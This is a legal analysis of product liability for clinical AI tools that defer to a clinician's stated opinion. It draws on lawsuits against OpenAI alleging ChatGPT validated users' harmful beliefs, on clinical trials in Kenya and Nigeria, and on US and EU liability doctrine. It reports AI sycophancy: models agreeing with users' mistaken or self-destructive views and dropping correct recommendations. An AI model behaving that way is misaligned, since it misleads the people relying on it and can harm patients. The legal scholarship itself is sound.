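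### What the suits against OpenAI allege

In several pending lawsuits, the claimants complain that ChatGPT agreed with its users. They still have to prove their accounts of what it did, and none of the suits described here involves a clinician.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, Matthew and Maria Raine are suing over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who died by suicide in April 2025. The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by their lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that GPT-4o validated whatever Adam expressed, including his most self-destructive thoughts. It lists "heightened sycophancy" among features that OpenAI allegedly designed to make users psychologically dependent. It also claims that the design fails both the consumer-expectations test and the risk-utility test.

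Yet the complaint does not list sycophancy among the defects under its strict liability claim. It lists conflicting instructions, the lack of an automatic end to conversations about self-harm, and features that maximised engagement. The lawyers may have chosen these because they have ready alternative designs. According to the complaint, until May 2024 OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm, and the product still refused requests for copyrighted text. A rule that the company once had is easy to present as feasible. The 58-year-old has no alternative design that simple to propose, because a clinical tool that refused to discuss diagnoses would be useless.

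The Raines' lawyers also allege that OpenAI tested GPT-4o mostly with single messages, which they infer from a document the company published with GPT-5. GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time on those tests, but only 73.5% of the time in longer conversations. If the inference is right, a developer can get a perfect score on a test that does not resemble how people use the product. A vendor that tested its decision-support tool only with neutral queries would be in a similar position.

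The February 2026 order of the California Superior Court includes *Raine* among the coordinated ChatGPT cases. National Law Review reports that the claimants allege a "sycophantic design", and that OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service". If the court accepts OpenAI's description, it may never rule on the design. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August the judge approved a team of lawyers to lead the claimants' side. Families were still pursuing their claims on 1 December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

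The suit by the Florida pastor, Scott Winters, is closer to the running case because it concerns a missed diagnosis. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* reports his allegation that ChatGPT described tenderness in his groin as "not something dangerous" before his pulmonary embolism. OpenAI responds that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. *AI in Health Care*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, counts eight claims, including defective design under both strict liability and negligence. Winters also alleges that OpenAI knew of the danger because its published description of GPT-4o acknowledged a risk of emotional overreliance.

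It is unclear whether this was deference. Winters may have wanted reassurance, but the reports do not show how GPT-4o would have answered a user who listed the same symptoms without seeming to want reassurance.

In another complaint, described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, the claimants allege that GPT-4o suggested drugs to a user called Sam according to the experience he wanted. This would be agreeing to a user's wish, whereas the family doctor's tool accepted a belief. A court could find GPT-4o defective because its advice was dangerous whatever Sam believed, and such a ruling would not help the 58-year-old much.

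### Nippon Life and the refused client

As in the running case, the injured party in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, a federal case in Illinois, never used the software. Nippon, an insurer, alleges that Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024 and asked her lawyer a year later to reopen it. The lawyer refused because she had signed a release. Dela Torre then gave ChatGPT the lawyer's reply and asked whether she was being gaslighted, and it said yes. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) reports that Nippon alleges she dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to produce more than 60 filings.

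Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre to abuse the legal process and practising law without a licence, but it does not claim product liability. Stanford Law School's post argues that courts should nevertheless treat the dispute as a product case. It describes how sycophancy moves a conversation from explaining the law to applying it to the user's situation, then to changing the assessment because of what the user wants, and finally to drafting a document for court.

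The sequence also applies to the family doctor, but the clinical case is a cleaner test of whether deference itself is a defect. Illinois forbids unlicensed people to give legal advice, so the chatbot may have violated that rule just by applying the law to Dela Torre's case, whether or not it was sycophantic. Congress, by contrast, expected software to apply medical knowledge to a patient for a doctor's benefit, so the only complaint left is that the doctor's opinion changed the assessment.

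Nippon's case is a poor guide in other respects. The insurer lost money, and product liability law generally covers injury to people and damage to other property, leaving purely financial losses to other rules. The case also doesn't show whether Dela Torre's wishes changed ChatGPT's answer, because there is no neutral query to compare it with. Someone would have to give ChatGPT the same letter without the suggestion of gaslighting.

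The arguments in court show why a product claim could be attractive. OpenAI says that ChatGPT only predicts words and so cannot have the knowledge or intent that Nippon's claims require. As Kalish reports, Nippon replies that OpenAI is responsible for its tool "under traditional products liability doctrine". In an actual product claim, OpenAI's argument about intent would be largely irrelevant, because a product can be defective without having intentions. The case was still pending in October 2026.

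The Stanford post also proposes a safeguard that would suit clinical software. Before giving an individual recommendation, the system should ask for missing facts, separate what the user asserts from what the record shows, and present the counterarguments. In the running case, the tool might have listed haemorrhoids as the doctor's view and the anaemia as a finding that haemorrhoids rarely explain. The post cites no experiment with this safeguard, and the safeguard's effect on busy doctors is unknown.

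### Strict liability or negligence

Some scholars want strict liability for this sort of professional tool. Austin Litle, Morris and Das (2026) begin *When the Tool Breaks* with an appeal in which a lawyer relied on an AI research product that had invented quotations. The court removed the lawyer from the case and refused to pay for the work, but nobody brought the vendor into any proceeding. *When the Tool Breaks* proposes that vendors should be strictly liable if they choose a design that generates text unpredictably for high-stakes legal research when a feasible alternative would fabricate nothing.

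Their proposal fits the family doctor's tool in one way, since the vendor sells to a professional who is supposed to check the output. But software can check whether a quotation exists, while no database records the cause of the 58-year-old's bleeding. No design can avoid deference entirely and still use what the doctor says, so a rule that depends on a perfect alternative would rarely help a patient.

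Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* gives a qualified defence of negligence as the main basis for claims about foundation models, partly because negligence is flexible enough to suit systems that can do almost anything, and partly because it takes more account of benefits to people other than the developer and its customers. With clinical software, the clinic is the customer, and nearly everyone who gains or loses in the table above is a patient.

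It can be difficult to prove that a vendor was careless when nobody fully understands its system. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes that a claimant should be able to reach a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model clearly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance. Dropping a colonoscopy for a 58-year-old with bleeding and anaemia might qualify. An error in a subtler diagnosis, on which competent doctors could disagree, probably would not, and the claimant would need evidence of what the vendor did wrong.

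Strict liability and negligence should lead to the same result for most claims about deference, because section 2(b) already makes liability depend on foreseeable risks and reasonable alternatives. However, strict liability weakens the licence defence that succeeded in *Sampson*, and it applies to companies that sell a defective product they did not design. A vendor that rents another firm's model could therefore be strictly liable for deference that arose in training it had no part in. In negligence, the claimant would have to show that the vendor did something careless, such as choosing a model without testing it.

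Ramakrishnan points out that, under both approaches, the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating their own products and publishing what they find. A vendor that measures a flip rate of 40% and sells the tool anyway gives claimants their best evidence, while a vendor that never measures the rate can say it did not know. The law partly addresses this by holding manufacturers to what a reasonable manufacturer would have discovered. As more research appears on deference in medical models, vendors will find it harder to explain why they never tested for it.

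## Whether the clinician's own judgement breaks the chain from tool to injury

Even if a jury finds the tool's design defective, the 58-year-old must prove that the defect caused the injury. The vendor can reply that the doctor thought of haemorrhoids before opening the tool and was the one who ordered nothing further.

Courts first ask whether the defect was a but-for cause of the injury, meaning that the injury would not have happened without it. The claimant must show that this is more likely than not (a probability above 50%). Recovery is all or nothing, so a claimant who shows a 51% probability can recover in full.

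In a design claim, the court compares what happened with what would have happened if the doctor had used the safer version of the tool. The vendor may argue that the doctor would have made the same mistake with no tool, but that is the wrong comparison. The claimant must show that the safer version would have warned against the diagnosis of haemorrhoids and that the doctor would have heeded the warning.

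The comparison with no tool can sometimes help the claimant, though. Without the tool, a doctor who was only 70% sure might have phoned a colleague or referred the patient. In that case the tool's false reassurance changed what the doctor did, and nobody needs to guess how the doctor would have responded if the tool had disagreed.

### A harmful design with no provable victim

In the invented 10,000 consultations, the deferential tool let 700 wrong diagnoses pass. A tool answering a neutral query would have challenged 400 of those 700, or 57%. If doctors heed half of the challenges, the chance that the safer tool would have saved any one of the 700 patients is

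0.57 × 0.5 = 0.29

All 700 claimants lose, because a 29% chance that the safer design would have corrected the error does not show that it more likely than not would have. The vendor therefore pays nothing, even though the safer design would have corrected 200 of the errors.

The rule can also produce the opposite error. If doctors heeded 90% of challenges, the safer design would have helped only 360 of the 700 patients (51%), but all 700 could win.

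If jurors are asked separately whether the tool would have objected and whether the doctor would have listened, they might think each slightly more likely than not and find for the claimant without multiplying the two probabilities. The vendor's expert would point out that both have to be true, and that the probability of both may be below 50%.

The claimant's best answer is that 57% is an average over all kinds of wrong diagnosis, while the court is deciding about one patient. If the vendor kept the doctor's message, an expert can delete the doctor's opinion from it and run the rest 20 times on the same model. Suppose the tool recommends a colonoscopy in 19 of the 20 runs. The chance that it would have contradicted the doctor is then about 95%, and the claimant wins if the doctor had at least a 53% chance of following the recommendation. Using the 57% average, that chance would have to be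 at least 88%.

### Whether clinicians listen when a tool objects

The largest study comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult, a GPT-4o tool that reads the record as the clinician fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red signal before continuing, but may then ignore it. For clinicians without access, the tool ran in "shadow mode", logging its signals without showing them.

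At first the warnings changed little, and 35 to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red signal unresolved. Penda then appointed clinicians to champion the tool, coached individuals and told them how their rates compared with their colleagues'. The share fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the signals and stayed at 40% among the others. Physicians reviewing a sample of records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

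A fall from 40% to 20% seems to match the invented assumption that doctors heed half of all challenges, but only loosely, because clinicians also learned to avoid triggering red signals. The reviewers found a diagnostic error in about a fifth of the visits that ended with a green signal for diagnosis. The tool may have missed some of these errors by deferring to the clinician's diagnosis, which was in the record it read, but the study had no neutral query to test this.

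*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial in the same clinics. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, to work with or without AI Consult. An expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified.

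Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it, and the difference was not significant after statistical adjustment. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), a notice from a research centre whose members took part, still reports better decisions, based on experts' ratings of the written notes.

Notes can mislead a reader who has not seen the patient. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers wrote a care plan, received a language model's comments and could then revise the plan, the same order of events as in the family doctor's consultation. Physicians then examined and treated the same 660 patients. Academic doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians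 who had seen the patients found little or no improvement.

The health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, and they were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. This makes it harder for a claimant to argue that the doctor would have followed the advice because it was right.

The physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues were more responsive. When the model gave its opinion second, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. In 61 cases the physician already had full marks, so the score rose in 61% of the 85 cases where it could. But the trial used written cases and a tool built to point out disagreements, and a score could rise without the physician giving way to an objection.

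The table multiplies these rates by the two estimates of whether the safer tool would have objected.

| How often clinicians listen | Average case (57%) | Patient's own query rerun (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5%, red alerts followed fully (Agweyu and colleagues) | 11% | 19% |
| 33%, recommendations followed (Abaluck and colleagues) | 19% | 32% |
| 50%, the invented assumption | 29% | 48% |
| 61%, scores that could rise and did (Everett and colleagues) | 35% | 58% |
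| 77%, red alerts followed at least partly (Agweyu and colleagues) | 44% | 73% |

The claim fails at all five rates with the average figure, but succeeds at two of them with the rerun. Partial compliance is hard to interpret because a doctor who prescribed iron tablets but ordered no colonoscopy would have followed part of the advice and still missed the cancer. But the studies mix trivial suggestions with serious ones, and "consider bowel cancer" is harder to dismiss than most.

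A court would prefer evidence about this particular doctor. The doctor can testify, but a doctor who is also a defendant has a reason to claim they would have listened, since that moves some of the blame to the vendor. Logs would be better evidence. Penda could calculate how often each clinician left red signals unresolved, and if a vendor's records showed that the family doctor had changed course after eight of ten earlier objections, they would be stronger evidence than any clinical trial from another country. A vendor could also preserve the other half of the proof by running the neutral query in the background, as in shadow mode, and storing the answer, although few vendors will volunteer to collect evidence that could be used against them.

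### Presuming that the doctor would have listened

In failure-to-warn cases, many states presume that a user would have followed an adequate warning unless the manufacturer produces evidence that this user would not have. New Jersey's Supreme Court adopted this rule in *Coffman v. Keene* (1993), an asbestos case. If the rule applied to the tool's objections, a court would start by assuming a nearly 100% chance that the doctor would have listened, and even the average figure of 57% would be enough.

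The presumption that a user would have heeded a warning may not apply. It developed around manufacturers' warnings about their products, whereas "consider a colonoscopy" is a product's advice about a patient. The claimant could answer that both exist to stop a user from making a dangerous mistake. Even if that argument succeeded, the vendor would try to rebut the presumption with the trials from Kenya and Nigeria.

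*Lowe v. Cerner*, the case about the delayed oxygen monitoring, shows when a court will infer that a doctor would have listened to a warning. Keenan easily concluded that a jury could find that a warning about the changed start time would have prevented the injury. But the surgeon in *Lowe* already wanted monitoring to start at once, so a warning would have helped her get it. The family doctor, by contrast, wanted to treat haemorrhoids, so an objection would have had to change the doctor's mind.

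### Paying for a lost chance

Some states relax the all-or-nothing rule in medical cases. Under the loss-of-chance doctrine, the court treats the lost chance of a better outcome as the injury and awards damages in proportion to the chance lost. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a delay in diagnosing lung cancer had allegedly cut a man's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. He would probably have died either way, but Washington's Supreme Court let the claim go to a jury.

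The 58-year-old's family may need the loss-of-chance doctrine even against the doctor. Suppose the cancer was already advanced at the first visit, with a 40% chance of cure, which fell to 20% over the next fourteen months, and the patient then died. The family would recover nothing under the ordinary rule, because the patient would probably have died anyway. Loss of chance would entitle them to 20% of the full damages, matching the 20-percentage-point drop in the chance of cure.

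West Virginia's malpractice statute requires the family to prove that proper care would have given the patient a better than 25% chance of survival. In *Janet Graham v. Sunil Dhar* (2022), about a patient who bled after a heart procedure, the trial judge read the statute as requiring a 25% change in that chance, and the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed. A patient whose chance fell from 40% to 20% should therefore meet the threshold.

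Proportional damages would suit cases of deference very well. If each of the 700 patients in the invented example recovered two-sevenths (about 29%) of their damages, the vendor would pay the equivalent of 200 full awards, which matches the harm its design caused.

American courts are unlikely to go that far soon. They developed loss of chance for malpractice, and Massachusetts's highest court expressly limited it to malpractice when adopting it in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008). Texas rejects the doctrine even in malpractice cases. Courts that accept it also usually compensate for the loss of a medical chance, such as the chance that a tumour would have responded to earlier treatment. The 29% mostly concerns how a doctor would have behaved, which a judge may regard as an ordinary question of fact that the doctor's testimony can resolve.

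### When someone else's negligence takes over

A claimant who proves but-for cause can still lose if the doctor's conduct was a superseding cause, meaning a later act that becomes the only legal cause of the injury even if the vendor was also at fault. *Lowe* involved several possible superseding causes. The surgeon had approved an order without reading it, the hospital had configured the software badly and the nurses had missed a check of the patient's vital signs. The trial judge ruled for Cerner partly because the claimant's experts had not excluded these causes.

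Keenan held that the clinicians' mistakes did not necessarily break the chain. Under Virginia law an injury can have several legal causes. To avoid liability because of somebody else's negligence, the manufacturer must prove that this negligence caused the harm and that its own did not contribute "in the slightest degree". A later act also cannot be a superseding cause if the manufacturer's negligence set it in motion. Judge Wilkinson, dissenting, called it a "many hands" case in which the manufacturer's part was remote, and noted that the hospital's staff had used the software for six years without mishap.

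Virginia's test is generous to claimants. Courts elsewhere often ask whether the later act was foreseeable, and on that test the vendor of the family doctor's tool is still in a weak position. The doctor's wrong opinion came before the tool's answer, so it cannot be a later act. The decision to order nothing came later, but the tool had just encouraged it. The vendor would struggle to argue that it did not foresee a doctor's mistake, because it sells the tool as a check on such mistakes.

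The argument that the clinician misused the tool fails for much the same reason. Typing "I think this is haemorrhoids" into a box meant for clinical questions is ordinary use, and even if it were misuse, the vendor could have foreseen it.

The vendor has a stronger defence if the doctor was careless a second time. Suppose the patient came back after six months, now losing weight, and the doctor renewed the prescription without opening the tool. A jury could decide that the vendor's responsibility ended at that visit, at least for the harm caused by the last eight months of delay.

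Tschider (2024) argues in *Humans Outside the Loop* that companies benefit when a person has to supervise their AI, because that person can take the blame. Manufacturers have long used human error as a defence, and a human supervisor gives them more chances to use it. Her argument is strongest for consumers, who may have to supervise systems they cannot understand. A doctor is at least qualified to reject bad medical advice, though less likely to do so when it confirms the doctor's own view.

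### Cars that did not cause the crash

Carmakers have long made the vendor's argument that it did not start the accident. In February 1964, Erling Larsen was driving a Chevrolet Corvair in Michigan when a head-on collision drove the steering mechanism back into his head. He claimed that a better design would have spared him some or all of his injuries, not that the steering had caused the crash. General Motors replied that it had no duty to make its cars safer in a collision, because collisions are not part of a car's intended purpose.

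General Motors could cite *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), in which a federal appeals court had accepted that the company had no duty to design its cars for collisions, even though it could foresee that they would crash. But in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968), the Eighth Circuit sent Larsen's claim back to the trial court. The Seventh Circuit later summarised the reasoning in *Nanda v. Ford Motor Company*, explaining that collisions that injure people are foreseeable, so the manufacturer has a duty to consider them in its design. Most states came to agree, and lawyers now call this the crashworthiness doctrine.

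The doctor's mistake corresponds to the collision in *Larsen*. The tool did not cause the mistake, but the vendor could foresee it and sold a product that was supposed to limit the damage. *Larsen* is therefore a good answer to the claim that only the person who made the original mistake can be liable.

A manufacturer in such a case owes compensation only for injury beyond what the crash would have caused in a well-designed car. For the 58-year-old, that is whatever injury the 14 months of delay added. The vendor owes nothing for the cancer itself or for treatment the patient would have needed anyway.

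Courts disagree about what happens when nobody can separate the extra injury from the rest. In *Mitchell v. Volkswagenwerk Ag*, a 1982 decision under Minnesota law, a federal appeals court held that paraplegia cannot be divided into parts due to the driver and the car. If the design was a substantial factor, the manufacturer was liable, together with the driver, for the whole injury. *Products Liability* (Harvison, 1977) discusses the opposite approach in *Huddell v. Levin* (1976), where another appeals court required the claimant to show how to apportion the damage. A claimant who cannot show how much of a tumour's spread happened during the delay would be much better off in a court that follows *Mitchell*.

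The analogy has a serious gap, because a safer steering column protects the driver whatever the driver does, while an objection from a clinical tool protects the patient only if the doctor acts on it. The tool is closer to a smoke alarm. When an alarm fails to sound, the question remains whether the people in the house would have woken up and got out in time if it had.

McGuireWoods' *Decisions in Pelvic Mesh Suit Clarify West Virginia Products Liability Law*, a law firm's note on the 2024 appeal in *Shears v. Ethicon*, describes a rule that gives claimants some help. A claimant in West Virginia must identify a feasible design that substantially reduces the risk of the specific injury, but need not show that it would eliminate the risk. In the invented example, the safer tool cuts uncorrected errors from 850 to 650, or by 24%. It is debatable whether that is "substantial", but the reduction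 could be much larger for bleeding with anaemia, where the right answer is fairly obvious once someone mentions it. The rule concerns the alternative design, so the patient would still have to prove that the defect caused this injury.

### Whether "this tool may agree with you" is enough

A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a danger. The vendor might prefer to deal with the whole issue by displaying an on-screen warning that the tool may agree with users even when they are wrong.

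Under the learned intermediary rule, a maker of prescription drugs or devices generally meets its duty to warn by warning the clinician, who knows the patient and can weigh the risk, and does not also have to warn the patient. A tool that clinics buy by subscription is not a prescription product, but even without the rule its maker would probably have to warn only the doctor, because the doctor is the user and the 58-year-old never saw the screen. The rule and the Restatement's test for prescription products fit deference equally badly, because both rely on the clinician to protect the patient.

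The vendor must first have a duty to warn. In *Lowe*, Keenan found enough evidence of this duty in a single 2009 complaint from a doctor at another hospital, who reported that Cerner's software had moved a medication order to the next day. Cerner had responded by making the start time brighter on that hospital's screens. The complaint gave Cerner reason to know of the danger, even though it mentioned no injury. Cerner owed the duty to the surgeon as well as to the hospital that had bought the system. By the same reasoning, a vendor that had received even one report of its tool dropping a correct recommendation would find it hard to claim that it did not know of the danger.

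A vendor has no duty to warn of a danger that is obvious to the user, and it could argue that every doctor now knows that chatbots flatter people. That may be true in general, but a doctor can know this without knowing which answers the flattery has changed.

The general warning could work in theory. In the earlier example, a doctor who knew how often the tool defers would put the chance of error at 12% instead of 2%, and 12% is far too high to leave bleeding and anaemia uninvestigated.

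General warnings seem to do little. Abaluck and colleagues trained the Nigerian health workers to treat the model's feedback as potentially flawed and to adopt only what they agreed with, but the workers still chose among its recommendations hardly better than chance. That instruction is also useless against deference, because a doctor who defers to the tool does agree with it. Everett and colleagues reminded their physicians that the tool could make mistakes, yet scores for the diagnosis and next steps still fell in 8% of cases after the physicians consulted it.

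A better warning would tell the doctor what to do: "Enter the findings first. If you include your own diagnosis, the tool is more likely to miss an error in it." The vendor could add its measured flip rate. The warning would cost almost nothing, and a claimant could plausibly argue that a doctor who followed it would have seen the recommendation for a colonoscopy. But it depends on busy doctors remembering an instruction they may have read months earlier, and not having already written the diagnosis into the patient's record.

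The most useful warning would appear during the consultation and read, "Without your opinion, this tool would have recommended a colonoscopy." To display it, the software has to run the query without the clinician's opinion, and a vendor that has built this has already built the safer design. Under the Restatement, a manufacturer that can reasonably design out a danger generally has to do so, rather than leave a significant risk in place and warn about it. A general notice may defeat a failure-to-warn claim, but it should not defeat a design claim if running the second query was feasible.

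## How the European Union's new product liability rules would treat the same tool

In the European Union, the 58-year-old would not have to argue about whether software is a product, and would get more help proving the defect and its effect. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985. It makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if they were not careless, and it covers products that come onto the market after 8 December 2026.

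A directive works through national laws, which all 27 member states must have in force by 9 December 2026. Many will be late. In September, Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), three product liability lawyers, counted only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished and found no known progress in five states, including Spain. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Germany published its law on 27 October and that Austria still had no government bill on 4 December. In a state that misses the deadline, a patient generally cannot rely on the Directive itself against a private company and has to use the old national law, which the courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as that law's wording allows.

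Suppose the case arises in Germany. The vendor launches the tool in January 2027, the family doctor consults it in March, and the patient learns of the cancer in May 2028. If the tool had gone on sale in 2025, the 1985 rules would still apply unless a later update had changed it substantially. Replacing the language model might be such a change if it raised the risk in a way the vendor had not foreseen.

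### Health advice from a newspaper and from software

Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lists software as a product. The directive's recitals, which are explanations printed before the articles, add that this includes software used over the internet, and that the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. But recital 13 states that information is not a product, so the rules do not cover the content of media files or e-books. The vendor would argue that "this looks like haemorrhoids" is information.

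The best precedent is *VI v KRONE* (2021), a judgment of the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice. In December 2016 an Austrian newspaper printed a tip to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours. It should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction and sued the publisher. The court ruled that such an article "does not constitute a defective product", according to its press release, *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021). The EU's 1985 product liability law covered movable goods but not services, and the court regarded the advice as a service unrelated to the paper it was printed on. A scholarly comment, *Product Liability for Information products?*, supports the result but not all of the court's arguments.

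The horseradish advice was wrong regardless of the medium that carried it. The tool's agreement with the family doctor, by contrast, did not exist until the software ran, and nobody at the vendor wrote it or could have corrected it before the doctor saw it. Recital 13 describes software as able to cause damage "through its execution", which fits this case well.

Two other parts of the recitals help the patient. The recitals list AI systems as an example of software. Many AI systems produce only information, so excluding everything that software puts into words would leave many of them outside the law. The recitals also treat the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as a component of that system. Traffic data is information too, but it affects how safely the system works.

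The boundary probably lies between text the software passes on and an answer it works out. If the tool displayed a textbook page with a misprinted dose, the fault would lie in the page, as in *KRONE*. In the running case, the tool suggested a colonoscopy when the query was neutral but not when the doctor added an opinion to the same findings, so the fault is in how the software processes its input. But the Court of Justice has not ruled on the point and the Directive does not define "information", so a vendor would have good reason to raise it in the first cases.

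### The safety that the public may expect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Unlike in many American courts, the claimant does not have to identify a reasonable alternative design, although evidence of one would help. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so the patient could not win just by showing that a rival tool defers less to its users.

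The test is how safe the public at large is entitled to expect the product to be, not what any particular person expects. This weakens the vendor's argument that doctors know chatbots tend to agree with their users. A patient who learns that the doctor checked a diagnosis with software would expect the software to look for mistakes. But the needs of the intended users also count, and the vendor could argue that a trained doctor needs less protection than a consumer.

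Article 7 requires a court to consider all the circumstances, including the product's reasonably foreseeable use. According to the recitals, this includes misuse that is "not unreasonable", such as mistakes by someone whose concentration has lapsed. That description easily covers a busy doctor who enters a guess along with the findings, even if the instructions are to enter only the findings. Under the recitals, a warning also cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. An on-screen notice that the tool may agree with mistakes would therefore protect the vendor less than it might in the United States.

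For a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage", another listed circumstance is any failure to fulfil that purpose. The recitals give a smoke alarm as an example. A tool that defers to its user's mistake is like an alarm that detects smoke but does not sound because someone in the house has said the smoke is probably from the toaster.

Whether the comparison holds depends on what the vendor sold. If the vendor advertises the product as a second opinion on diagnoses, preventing harm is one of its main purposes. It is not obvious that preventing harm is the "very purpose" of a product that drafts letters, codes bills and also answers clinical questions. The failure is also only one of several circumstances. The public is not entitled to expect a tool to catch every cancer, since none does. The public may also expect a tool not to send healthy people for colonoscopies, so the false challenges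 in the 10,000 invented consultations still count in the vendor's favour.

Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes, so the vendor cannot defend itself by saying that nobody planned it. Once one patient has proved that a version of the tool is defective, a court may treat other products from the same series as defective without new proof. For software, the series could include the copies at every clinic that used the same version.

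### Getting the vendor's evidence

Pre-trial exchange of documents is routine in American courts but limited in much of Europe. Article 9 partly makes up for this by requiring that courts be able to order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has brought a case and presented enough facts to make the claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees them.

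A doctor's expert report should be enough to make the 58-year-old's claim plausible if it shows that the tool recommended a colonoscopy on the neutral query but not when given the opinion. The patient could then ask for the record of the consultation, the version of the model, the vendor's standing instructions to it, and any tests for deference. The vendor may also have to produce new documents, but the recitals describe these as compilations of existing evidence and do not suggest that a court could order the vendor to run an experiment. If the vendor never measured the flip rate and has since retired the model, Article 9 would give the patient little evidence on the central point.

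The article also covers only the parties to the case. If the patient has not sued the clinic, and the clinic holds the only copy of the doctor's message, national rules decide whether the patient can get the message.

### Presuming the defect and its effect

The claimant has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but in certain situations Article 10 requires courts to presume the defect, the causal link or both. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

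| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes | In the running case |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant did not disclose evidence as required | Defect | Useful if the vendor withholds its logs or tests, but not if it never tested |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | Depends on device law and, later, the AI Act |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage | Defect | Unlikely, since a fluent wrong answer is nothing like an exploding bottle |
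| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | Promising, because late diagnosis is what one would expect |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Possible, but the vendor has a good reply |

The presumption about typical damage could change the result most. In the American version of the invented example, all 700 patients with uncaught errors would lose, because a safer tool had only a 29% chance of helping each of them. Under the Directive, a patient who had proved the defect could argue that a late diagnosis is typical of a tool that confirms wrong ones, and the court would presume that the defect caused the delay.

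The vendor could answer with the same statistics, which give a 71% chance that the safer tool would not have helped. In Germany, a party normally has to prove the opposite to rebut a statutory presumption, and a 71% probability may not convince a judge. All 700 patients might then recover damages, although the safer design would have corrected only 200 of the errors. The Directive might therefore overcompensate a group that American law would undercompensate.

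That outcome is far from certain. According to the recitals, courts should look mainly to similar cases to decide what damage is typical, and there are none yet. A court might also define the typical damage more narrowly, as harm to patients whose doctors would have listened if the tool had disagreed with them.

The last presumption in the table addresses the complexity of AI. The claimant has to give reasons why proof is excessively difficult but does not have to prove the difficulty or explain how the system works. The claimant then only has to show that the defect, or its role in the injury, is likely. The Directive does not specify how likely it must be. The recitals contrast this standard with national ones that often require "a high degree of probability", so it may mean something close to the ordinary American standard of more than 50%. In the earlier calculation, there was a 58% chance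 that the safer tool would have helped a patient whose own query had been rerun and whose doctor heeded 61% of objections. A 58% chance might be too low for the usual German standard but high enough for this one.

The vendor replies that proving deference is not excessively difficult, because an expert can show it without inspecting the model, by entering the same case with and without the opinion. The main uncertainty about causation is how the doctor would have reacted, which has little to do with technology. But the Directive mentions technical complexity only as a particular source of difficulty, so a court could accept others. The patient's argument is strongest if the old model is no longer available to test. Lanphear and colleagues report that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from their drafts, which would make the presumption easier to obtain there, if EU law allows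 the change.

### The state-of-the-art defence

Article 11 excuses a manufacturer if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the manufacturer knew. By the end of 2026, several research groups had measured deference in medical models with methods any vendor could copy, so a vendor that launched in January 2027 would struggle to show that nobody could have discovered the defect.

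This removes an advantage that a vendor might gain under negligence law by not testing. A vendor that can still update its tool also cannot rely on what was known at launch, because the defence covers the whole time the product is under its control. The vendor cannot escape liability by saying that a later update introduced the deference. Most national drafts keep the defence, as Germany does for software, but Finland will continue to exclude it.

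In *Sampson*, a licence term that gave the physicians the final decision protected the developer. Under Article 15, a term like that could not exclude or limit the vendor's liability to the patient, though the vendor could still point to it as part of how it presented the product.

### When the third party is the doctor

Under Article 13, a manufacturer is no less liable because a third party's act or omission also contributed to the damage. Its liability can be reduced only if the injured person, or someone they are responsible for, was at fault. A patient is not responsible for the doctor's diagnosis, so the doctor's mistake would not reduce the manufacturer's liability.

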